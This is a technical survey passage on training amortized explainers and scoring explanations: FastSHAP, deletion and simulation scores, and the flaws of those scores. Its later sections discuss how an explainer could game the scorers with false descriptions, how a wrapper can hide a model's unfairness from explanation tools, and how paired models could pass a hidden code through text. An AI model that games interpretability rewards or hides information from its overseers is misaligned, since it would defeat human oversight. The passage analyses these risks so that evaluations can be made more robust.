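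This example takes four runs of the model, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. An image divided into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, samples the subsets, but it has to repeat the sampling for every input. An amortized explainer does most of the computation once, during training.

### A regression with one solution

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such an explainer without ever computing a true Shapley value. They draw an input $x$, a class $y$ and a random subset $S$, and minimize

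$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y,S}\left[\left(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's parameters. The weights must also sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)$. The sampling leaves out the empty and full sets, and draws any other set with probability proportional to

$$w(S)=\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{(d-1)!}.$$

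A sufficiently flexible network can give each input and class its own weights, so the loss splits into a separate regression for each pair. Jethani and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem that the solution of this regression is the Shapley value. The reason is fairly simple. With a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the sum, the best weights satisfy

$$\sum_{S\ni i}w(S)\left[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{k\in S}\phi_k\right]=c$$

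for every feature $i$, with the same constant $c$. Now subtract the equation for feature $j$ from the equation for feature $i$. Sets that contain both features cancel. The remaining sets pair up as $T\cup\{i\}$ and $T\cup\{j\}$, where $T$ contains neither feature, and their weights $w(T\cup\{i\})$ sum to 1. This leaves

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_T w(T\cup\{i\})\left[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\right].$$

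The Shapley formula gives the same difference for every pair of features, and Shapley values have the same total, so the two sets of weights must be identical.

In the two-feature example, the regression minimizes $(0.4-\phi_1)^2+(0.2-\phi_2)^2$ with $\phi_1+\phi_2=0.8$. Without the constraint, the answer would be 0.4 and 0.2, which total 0.2 too little. Adding half the shortfall to each gives 0.5 and 0.3, as before. FastSHAP can apply the same correction to the network's outputs, and Jethani and colleagues prove that this always brings the outputs closer to the true values or leaves them unchanged.

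The guarantee assumes enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimization. In practice, FastSHAP came close to the true values on tabular census, news and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. For images, nobody can compute the true values, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how often an evaluation model still gave the original label. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and includes GradCAM, a fast gradient-based method, for comparison.

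| Method | Agreement when removing top patches (lower is better) | Agreement when keeping top patches (higher is better) | Training time, minutes | Time to explain 1,000 images, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 694 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden patches set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | None | 454 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate value function | 0.54 | 0.86 | 362 | 460 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | None | 0.38 |

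Counting training, FastSHAP takes less computing time than ordinary KernelSHAP after about 1,530 images, and less than the surrogate version of KernelSHAP after about 720. It isn't clearly more accurate, because the surrogate version did better when patches were kept. The accuracy results also don't show how well the explanations describe the original classifier, because the evaluation model was a network trained on partly hidden images, much like the one that supplied FastSHAP's value function.

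### Mask explainers have many solutions

A mask explainer instead chooses which features to keep or delete, trying to maximize a deletion score directly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tests one called Gradient Search. It gives each word an adjustable number, uses the numbers to sample a mask, and runs the target model on the masked text. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original prediction, with a penalty for keeping too many words. Gradient Search repeats this process for every input, unlike the amortized explainers L2X and INVASE.

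Several explanations often tie for the best deletion score. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review is positive if it contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 10% confident if it contains neither. If a review contains both words and the explainer may keep only one, either word earns the same sufficiency score, so the explainer can choose between them on any basis, including one that encodes the answer. Scores that depend only on the ranking of features leave even more freedom, because weights of 0.9 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.5 and 0.3. The Shapley regression has one solution for this review, a weight of 0.4 for each word.

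Having one solution gives the explainer a definite target, but the explanation can still be incomplete. A second classifier might be 10% confident with neither word, 50% with one and 90% with both, and it would also get weights of 0.4 and 0.4. Deleting "superb" would lower its confidence to 50% but leave the first classifier's at 90%, and nobody could predict this difference from the weights.

Mask explainers can also be hard to optimize. Hase and colleagues gave several methods a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation. In all 20 comparisons in their main results, Gradient Search did worse than trying random masks and keeping the best-scoring one.

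### Training on rough estimates

FastSHAP avoids the need for true Shapley values by using a special loss. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use ordinary regression and train the explainer on cheap, noisy estimates. Let $a(x)$ be the true attribution, $\tilde a(x)$ an estimate that is correct on average, and $a_\theta(x)$ the explainer's output. Then

$$\mathbb E\left\|a_\theta(x)-\tilde a(x)\right\|^2=\mathbb E\left\|a_\theta(x)-a(x)\right\|^2+\text{noise variance}.$$

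The explainer can't change the noise variance, so it minimizes its error by outputting the true attribution. In the two-feature example, adding the features in a random order gives an estimate of either 0.4 or 0.6 for the first feature's value. Squared error is lowest at the average of the two, 0.5, which is the true value. If the developer always added the first feature first, every estimate would be 0.4, and the explainer would learn 0.4 instead of 0.5.

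Covert and colleagues conclude that noise mainly slows training, while bias makes the explainer learn the wrong function. They report that their method often runs about ten times faster than existing approaches. This is encouraging for causal objectives because a developer could run a few interventions on each of many inputs instead of measuring every effect precisely. However, if the chosen value function $v(S)$ misrepresents how the model uses its features, even unbiased estimates of it will give a wrong account of the model, and averaging more samples won't help.

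An amortized explainer can also be accurate on average but badly wrong on a particular input. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a lukewarm restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. A computationally intensive reference method identified the phrase "not amazing" as important, but the amortized explainer missed it.

Their remedy is to detect the doubtful cases and use more computation on them. One way to detect them is to train several copies of the explainer from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs vary. Another is to train a network to predict the explainer's error. If the estimated error is too high, the method combines the amortized explanation with a sampled one. In the restaurant example, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

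The savings depend on how many inputs need the extra work. Sampling 12 random orders of 100 words takes 1,201 model runs, so if 10% of inputs need this, the average is about 120 runs per input. The detectors can miss some errors, though, because every copy of the explainer learns from the same value function. If the model behaves oddly when words are missing, the copies could all produce the same wrong attribution.

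### One explainer for ten scores

*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains an amortized explainer on a combination of deletion and perturbation scores. The preprint, titled *DeepFaith*, reports tests on 12 combinations of dataset and target model. In each test, Guo and colleagues ranked the explanation methods on ten faithfulness metrics and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average in ten tests and tied for the best in the other two. For one classifier, it explained an image in 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients and 121 for LIME, two widely used methods.

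The preprint also shows why the explainer first imitates existing explanations. On a retinal scan test that deletes features in order of importance, the explainer scored 0.643 with the full training method and 0.540 with imitation alone. It scored only 0.169 when trained solely on the correlation between weights and measured effects, because the optimization didn't converge.

These results show that the explainer learned to satisfy the metrics. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select its training examples and to evaluate it. In the abstract of *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, they also claim to prove that one explanation method can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof in the preprint starts by assuming that some list of weights fits every possible choice of deletions as well as any list can.

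Such a list doesn't always exist. The earlier classifier's confidence rises by 0.8 for "superb", "excellent" or both, and by another 0.1 for "crisp". Deleting "crisp" lowers its confidence more than deleting "excellent" does, so "crisp" should have the larger weight. But deleting "superb" and "excellent" together lowers confidence by 0.8, while deleting "superb" and "crisp" lowers it by only 0.1, which requires "excellent" to have the larger weight. No list of weights can satisfy both conditions, so the proof doesn't resolve the conflict between metrics that Shanklin and colleagues found.

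### Inputs the model never saw

Every method so far depends on what the target model outputs when features are missing. Most models can't accept an incomplete input, so the developer has to fill the gaps with something, such as zeros, average values or a special mask symbol. The filled-in input is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

The usual objection is that a drop in confidence might come from the strangeness of the input rather than the missing information. Hase and colleagues found this argument incomplete because, for a particular trained model, replacing the features did cause the drop. Training on such inputs might have changed the reaction, but it would also have produced a different model.

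Their own objection is that readers expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, and these scores may not. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting values of its parameters. Now suppose two models trained from different random starts treat every real word the same way, and both give "superb" a 95% chance of being positive. If one gives the mask symbol 90% and the other gives it 20%, the importance of "superb" is 5 points in the first model and 75 in the second.

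Hase and colleagues also measured how much the choice of replacement matters by deleting the same random words from language models' inputs in five ways and recording the loss of accuracy. On movie-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with its mask symbol, which BERT had seen during pretraining. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner) also reports that models systematically give unreliable probabilities under the perturbations used for explanations.

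A developer who controls the target model can train it on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete inputs improved by up to 22.9 points. The five kinds of replacement had given quite different results before this training, but the four they retested gave nearly the same results after it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and finds that importance measures based on masking become consistently more faithful.

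After this training, explanations with good deletion scores were often harder to find. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the comprehensiveness of the best random masks fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. Hase and colleagues think that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs because more combinations of words push the model's confidence to an extreme. An explainer trained with the score as a reward could exploit those reactions. But the retrained model might also rely on more of the text, in which case deleting a few words would actually affect its confidence less.

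Some ways of getting a high score don't depend on unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues' strongest search method starts from ten random masks and keeps changes that improve the score. On questions about medical evidence, it found fragments that made ordinary models an average of 20.8 points more confident than the full document did, and models trained on incomplete inputs 20.3 points more confident. A fragment can raise confidence by omitting evidence against the prediction, like the discharge note without "denies", so training models on fragments doesn't fix the problem.

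### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A target model can behave differently on real inputs than on the inputs used to test it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to hide unfairness. According to Hsia and colleagues, a wrapper around the classifier prevents two popular explanation methods from identifying a sensitive feature as the most important one, even though the classifier relies on it.

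Hsia and colleagues manipulated the scores without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed, and they wrapped the model in code that used this detector. For complete texts, the wrapped model returned the original model's output. It set the confidence in the predicted label to 1 when the detector classified the text as containing only the highlighted words, and to 0 when it classified those words as removed.

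If the model's original confidence is $c$, sufficiency can then reach $1-c$ and comprehensiveness can reach $c$, with higher being better for both, so their sum is at most 1. The average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on movie reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on the yes-or-no reading questions.

Hsia and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a high deletion score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, but they gamed the score by changing the target model. An explainer trained against a frozen target can't change the target. It can only search for deletions to which the target already reacts strongly, as in Hase and colleagues' experiments. The risk is greater if the explainer and target share parameters, or if the developer trains both on the score. Training could then increase the reward by changing how the target reacts to incomplete inputs, while its behavior on real inputs stays the same.

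### Explaining a surrogate

FastSHAP's default value function avoids showing incomplete inputs to the target model. Jethani and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the target's output from randomly masked inputs. The ideal surrogate returns the target's average output over all real inputs that match the visible features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\left[f(x')\mid x'_S=x_S\right],$$

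where $f$ is the target model and $x'$ is a random real input. For a loan model, if only an applicant's income is visible, the surrogate gives the model's average output for applicants with that income.

An ideal surrogate depends only on what the target does with real inputs, so wrappers that react to incomplete inputs can't affect it. It also needs just one run per subset. But some surrogates don't describe the target. *Don't be fooled*, by Jethani and colleagues, fits its surrogate to the true labels, so it measures what the features reveal about the label. FastSHAP's surrogate learns from the target's outputs.

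Critics object that the resulting explanation describes the surrogate rather than the original model. Hase and colleagues make this point about EVAL-X, and Hsia and colleagues say that a retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. The objection would hold even if the surrogate were perfect.

Suppose half of all loan applicants have high incomes and live in one postcode, and the other half have low incomes and live in another. Model A looks only at income, and Model B looks only at postcode. Both give high-income applicants a 90% chance of approval and everyone else 10%, so they agree on every real applicant. The table shows the Shapley values for a high-income applicant under two value functions. One uses an ideal surrogate, and the other replaces missing features with values from random applicants.

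| Target model | Missing features | Weight of income | Weight of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses income | Random values | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, uses postcode | Random values | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, uses income | Surrogate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, uses postcode | Surrogate | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The surrogate gives the two models the same explanation because it learned only from applicants on whom they agree. Random replacement reveals the difference, but only by combining a high income with a low-income postcode, which never happens in the data. An explanation method therefore can't tell these models apart without testing them on unfamiliar inputs.

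Jethani and colleagues defend the surrogate by arguing that it measures the information each feature provides, rather than how the model's formula depends on that feature. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which facts about real applicants predict the decision. But it is a poor fit for causal faithfulness, because an explainer trained on this surrogate would learn to give the postcode half the credit in Model A, where changing the postcode has no effect. FastSHAP doesn't require a surrogate, and on bank marketing data it was similarly efficient when averages or random draws replaced missing values.

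Training the target model itself on incomplete inputs avoids the need for a second model, but it isn't an option for someone who must explain a model already in use. Retraining would produce a new model, and an explanation of it might not apply to the old one.

### Comparing the options on real edits

A developer could compare the value functions by how well their explanations predict the effects of realistic changes. For the loan model, the developer could find pairs of real applicants who differ in one feature and check whether features with larger weights produce larger changes in the model's output. If income and postcode are strongly but not perfectly related, some pairs will differ only in postcode. Those pairs would distinguish Model A from Model B without using impossible applicants.

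If the features always change together, no such pairs exist. The developer then has to decide whether the explanation needs to cover new combinations. A bank that expects high earners to move into the cheaper postcode should test those cases directly, even though they differ from the model's training data. If the combinations can't occur, the difference between the two models may not matter to applicants, but it would still matter to an auditor checking whether the model uses postcode.

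In a second experiment, the developer could train ten copies of the target from different random starting points and compare their explanations to see how much of an explanation is due to chance. If the copies respond alike to realistic edits but their attributions differ widely under one value function, that value function is probably measuring arbitrary reactions to missing features. If the copies respond differently to realistic edits, their attributions should differ too.

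To choose a training reward, the developer would also need to train an explainer on each value function, with the target frozen, and check the explainer's predictions on the real pairs throughout training, because a value function that gives sensible attributions at first could still be easy to exploit. The best reward would be the one that most improves predictions about real edits for the same amount of computation, even if another produces a higher deletion score.

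## Do simulation scores for neurons and features reward what the description says?

Deletion scores require running the target model on damaged inputs. For simulation scores, the developer instead records the model's internal activity while it processes ordinary text. The explainer describes one internal part of the model, such as a neuron, and scores well if a simulator that reads the description can predict when that part is active. But the simulator could also do well because the test items are easy to guess, in which case the score is weak evidence about the description.

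### Predicting activations from a description

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method. They showed GPT-4 the text excerpts on which a GPT-2 neuron was most active, along with the neuron's activations, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) of other excerpts. They released a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2.

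The simulation score is the correlation between real and predicted activations. If $a_{st}$ is the real activation at token $t$ of excerpt $s$, and $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens in all excerpts. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

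A vague description can get a moderate score. Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens each, and the neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in the first and all zero in the second. A description that identifies the right token scores 1. A description that conveys only the topic of the first excerpt might lead the simulator to predict the same activation for all four of its tokens, which scores 0.38. A description that names a wrong token in that excerpt scores −0.14. An explainer that has to guess the token would therefore score higher on average with the vague description, unless its guesses are right more than about 46% of the time.

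The score also depends on which excerpts are used. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of about 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. If the test used only the strongest activations, "snow and skiing" would score well, and training would not reward the explainer for mentioning the animals. The proportions may differ in language models, but the incentive would be the same.

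### Sparse-autoencoder features, detection and fuzzing

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that approximates the target model's activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few fixed directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. One such autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features for a layer that outputs 4,096 numbers per token. These features are directions inside the model, unlike the input features in the previous two sections.

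Simulating that many features takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposed yes-or-no tests that need less. In detection, a language model reads the description and an excerpt and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on excerpts where the feature is active with the accuracy on excerpts where it isn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

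Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. People's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fit the text had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Disagreements between the tests can also be useful, since a description that names the right word but not the context in which the feature responds to it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

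Most features are rarely active, so random test excerpts are nearly useless. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a feature that is active on about one token in 10,000. Ten random 64-token excerpts would have about a 94% chance of containing no active token, assuming active tokens occur independently. Any description that led the scorer to answer "no" every time would then get a perfect score. Developers therefore add excerpts in which they know the feature is active, but how they choose and present those excerpts can reveal the answers.

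### An explainer that outscored its reference labels

A developer can use simulation scores to select the descriptions that an explainer learns to imitate. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce fine-tuned an explainer with 8 billion parameters and used it to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They report that its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Such metrics can't establish that people would find the descriptions equally useful.

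Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built their simulator in the same way as Choi and colleagues. Their method defines the ideal description of a direction $v$ as the one with the highest simulation score:

$$E^*=\arg\max_E\ \mathbb E_x\left[\operatorname{corr}_t\left(a_v(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\right)\right],$$

where $a_v(x,t)$ is the real activation along $v$ at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the simulator's prediction from description $E$. For the features of Llama 3.1 8B, they used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database, as reference labels. They inserted each feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word and trained the explainer to write the matching label. They then tested it on 1,550 features that it had not seen. The table shows simulation scores multiplied by 100, along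 with a language model's rating, out of 100, of how closely each description matched the label.

| Source of the descriptions | Simulation score | Match with label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters trained | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, small add-on trained | 45.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned in advance | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 70.3 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 40.1 |
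| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 58.5 |
| Reference labels | 43.3 | 100 |

The trained Llama explainers in the table scored about two points higher than the labels they were trained to imitate. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes in the labels. If the mistakes are fairly random, an explainer can learn the pattern behind the labels, much as an amortized explainer can learn accurate attributions from noisy estimates.

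Some of the evidence supports this. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that got the lowest possible rating for matching the label. They attributed 43.5% of these mismatches to a wrong or ambiguous label and only about 27% to ordinary explainer errors. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer described phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Bad labels are probably less common among the other features, though, because Li and colleagues chose cases where the explainer and the label disagreed completely.

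Wording could also explain part of the gap. The simulator had learned from Neuronpedia labels. An explainer that imitates thousands of labels will tend to use their most typical phrasing, and the simulator may predict activations more accurately from that phrasing than from an unusual label that is just as true. To test this, researchers could paraphrase both sets of descriptions into the same style and score them again with a simulator trained on other data.

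Gaming seems a less likely explanation, because Li and colleagues trained the explainer to imitate labels and didn't use its simulation score as a reward, so it had no opportunity to search for wording that exploits the simulator. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained an explainer directly on the score.

The explainer also learned to do more than write typical labels. Li and colleagues tested it on complete activation vectors, which have no reference labels and which it had not been trained on. The fully trained explainer scored 49.7. The best of the untrained model's five attempts scored 43.3, and reusing the label of the most similar feature scored 38.9. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the effects of changing activations and prompts.

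### Rules that never read the description

A scorer could do well by using clues in the test items instead of the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) looked for such clues in public test data, including fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. For each feature, the test has 20 excerpts where the feature is active and five where it isn't. The active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software centered 91.3% of them on the token with the strongest activation.

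In an active excerpt, the software marks the tokens with strong activations, which almost always include the middle one. In an inactive excerpt, it marks a set number of tokens at pseudo-random positions, which are chosen the same way each time and almost never include the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked is therefore nearly always right. The number of marks also helps distinguish the excerpts, since active ones have 1.9 on average and inactive ones have 3.6. The table compares such rules with language models that read the descriptions.

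| Test data | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small features, fuzzing | Is the middle token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small features, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B features, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | Is the excerpt among the first five? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

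The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations. The last rule works because OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used the rule, but the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from recognizing the right excerpts without knowing which tokens matter, as in the earlier example with two excerpts.

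Chen gives a limit on what any rule based only on the marks can achieve. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks on active and inactive excerpts, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12\left(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, every inactive excerpt has a mark at one particular position, compared with only 4.3% of active ones. The distance is therefore at least 0.957, which allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. If the marks on active and inactive excerpts followed the same distribution, the distance would be zero and no such rule could beat chance.

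These clues matter more if a scorer learns from data that contains them. Chen trained a small language model on descriptions and stored excerpts for 360 features to predict which tokens would be active. It scored 0.526 on 100 new features, while the same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as high. The score of the model trained with descriptions fell by 63%, to 0.193, on excerpts that Chen had cut from ordinary text at random points. A developer who used this scorer as a reward would be relying on a model that had learned to make its predictions mostly from the layout of the test excerpts.

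These findings call for caution, partly because Chen is the preprint's only author. The stored results also don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to guess which version was used. A wrong guess would affect the positions of marks in inactive excerpts. If those positions were completely random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, still above the language models' average, but it would win on only 523 of the 1,001 stored runs. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on this guess.

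Chen also did not show that the clues change which features appear best described. Chen scored 49 features on both the stored excerpts and the randomly cut ones, using a commercial model called Jev as the simulator. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The planned test didn't detect harm to the rankings, but it used one simulator and might have missed a moderate effect. The language models also got most fuzzing items right when the middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer, which suggests that they weren't relying on the clue, though there were very few such items.

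On randomly cut excerpts, the simulators got most of their information from the descriptions. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, which fell to 0.013 when Chen swapped the descriptions among features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Predicting the same position in every excerpt scored at most 0.015.

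### What an explainer could gain from these clues

A clue that works without a description doesn't directly reward bad descriptions. The developer compares several descriptions of the same feature on the same excerpts, so a scorer that followed only the clue would give them all the same score, and the explainer would learn nothing from it. If the scorer used the clue on some items and the description on others, the score differences between descriptions would shrink, as they do when a simulator sometimes ignores the explanation.

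However, an explainer trained by reinforcement learning might learn to put the clue into the description. For example, it could write "This feature responds to the token in the middle of the excerpt", which is false for almost every feature. On the stored fuzzing items, a scorer that followed this description would still do nearly as well as the middle-token rule, and the same description would work for nearly all of the 500 features. Chen didn't train explainers, so this is an inference about what such training could produce. Cutting excerpts at random points would remove the benefit of such a description.

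Reusing examples creates a similar opportunity. Chen found that delphi tests each description on 50 excerpts, including 10 it has already shown the explainer. An explainer could raise its score by describing those 10 closely, even if the description didn't apply to other text. Using separate excerpts for writing and scoring descriptions would prevent this.

The score also has to be reliable enough to train on. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different texts, excerpts, explainers and phrasings. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect. When they drew new excerpts at random, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero on both target models. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the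 top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

Those figures compare different features, while a training reward compares descriptions of one feature on the same excerpts, which is easier. Chen's data includes 49 features with more than one description, and most of these have two. When Chen split each feature's excerpts in half, the description that scored best on one half was not the best on the other for 25% to 31% of features, compared with 52% by chance. Training can average out these random errors if the developer draws new excerpts often enough, but choosing the best description from a single small test would often favor one that scored well by luck.

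Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, simulation scores had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.93 on the two target models, but fuzzing scores had only 0.24 and 0.27. A paraphrase should keep the meaning, so much of the variation in fuzzing scores must come from the exact wording or from randomness in the scorer's answers. An explainer could learn to exploit the exact wording. Fuzzing scores had the highest correlation with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, but that comparison doesn't show whether the scores would stay the same after rewording.

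### Descriptions that miss the causal role

Even a perfectly fair simulation score would only test when a neuron is active, whereas a causal objective is supposed to measure what the neuron does to the target model's output. For example, a neuron might reliably activate on years while the model relies on other neurons to work out which year comes next.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, taken from OpenAI's 2023 study, in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all text that referred to the described concept and on no other text. The second checked whether the neuron carried the concept's effect on the model's output, in which case changing the neuron should change the output accordingly. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high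 error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

This result seriously weakens the case for treating a simulation score as a measure of causal faithfulness. It may partly reflect the choice to describe single neurons, since a model can spread one concept over many of them. To describe one neuron accurately, the explainer would then have to say that it contributes very little, and a simulation score doesn't reward that.

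Paulo and colleagues' remedy, intervention scoring, tests whether a description fits the effect of changing a feature. They let the target model continue a prompt normally, then increase the feature's activation and generate a second continuation. A language model, the scorer, reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is. For a description $z$, the score is

$$S(z)=\mathbb E_x\left[\mathbb E_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb E_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\right],$$

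where $G(x)$ produces normal continuations of prompt $x$, $G_I(x)$ produces continuations with the changed feature, and $p$ is the scorer's probability. A description such as "English words" is about equally probable after either continuation, so it scores close to zero. "Words about reputation" scores well only if the intervention makes the target model write about reputation.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature that has this effect in Gemma 2 9B, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, close to chance. Across the features they tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. They used different descriptions for the two scores, one based on inputs and one based on effects, so the correlation doesn't mean the same description does well on one test and badly on the other. But an explainer trained only to predict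 activations would get little credit for correctly describing features like the reputation feature.

Intervention scores can also mislead, because a strong enough change can force the model to produce the same text whatever the prompt. That effect is easy to describe but may have nothing to do with the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-word probabilities. This makes the comparison fairer, but even a moderate change can produce activations that never occur on real text. The developer could reduce that risk by using feature activations from other real prompts, or by removing a feature where it is naturally active.

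A full description would cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Suppose a feature responds to phrases about auctions and makes the model more likely to use words about warfare. A simulation score would reward the explainer for mentioning auctions, and an intervention score would reward it for mentioning warfare. To train the explainer to report both, the developer would need to combine the two tests in the reward and score each claim separately, so that a good score on one didn't hide a bad score on the other.

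### Rebuilding an activation from text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) take a different approach with natural-language autoencoders. One model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second model reads only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. If $h$ is the original activation, $e$ is the text and $R(e)$ is the rebuilt activation, a simple version of the objective is to minimize

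$$\mathbb E\left\|h-R(e)\right\|^2.$$

This removes several of the problems above. The developer doesn't need reference labels, marked tokens or test excerpts. The description also has to account for the whole activation vector instead of one feature at a time, so a statement that would fit any activation does little to reduce the error.

However, the two models could use the text as a private code, an objection the Alignment Research Center raised to similar contest proposals. A writer that can choose between two synonyms at 50 places in a description can distinguish about $10^{15}$ activations without changing what the text means to a person.

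Oikarinen and Weng similarly warn that an explainer and simulator could share an uninterpretable code or a misunderstanding if they are the same model. They recommend using different models. This helps most if the two have never trained together, as the code in L2X shows.

If paraphrasing the text, as in the earlier test for carried answers, made the reconstruction much worse, that would suggest a code in the wording, although careless paraphrasing could also remove real detail. Paraphrasing would not expose a code that uses the content itself, such as mentioning Paris whenever some unrelated quantity is high.

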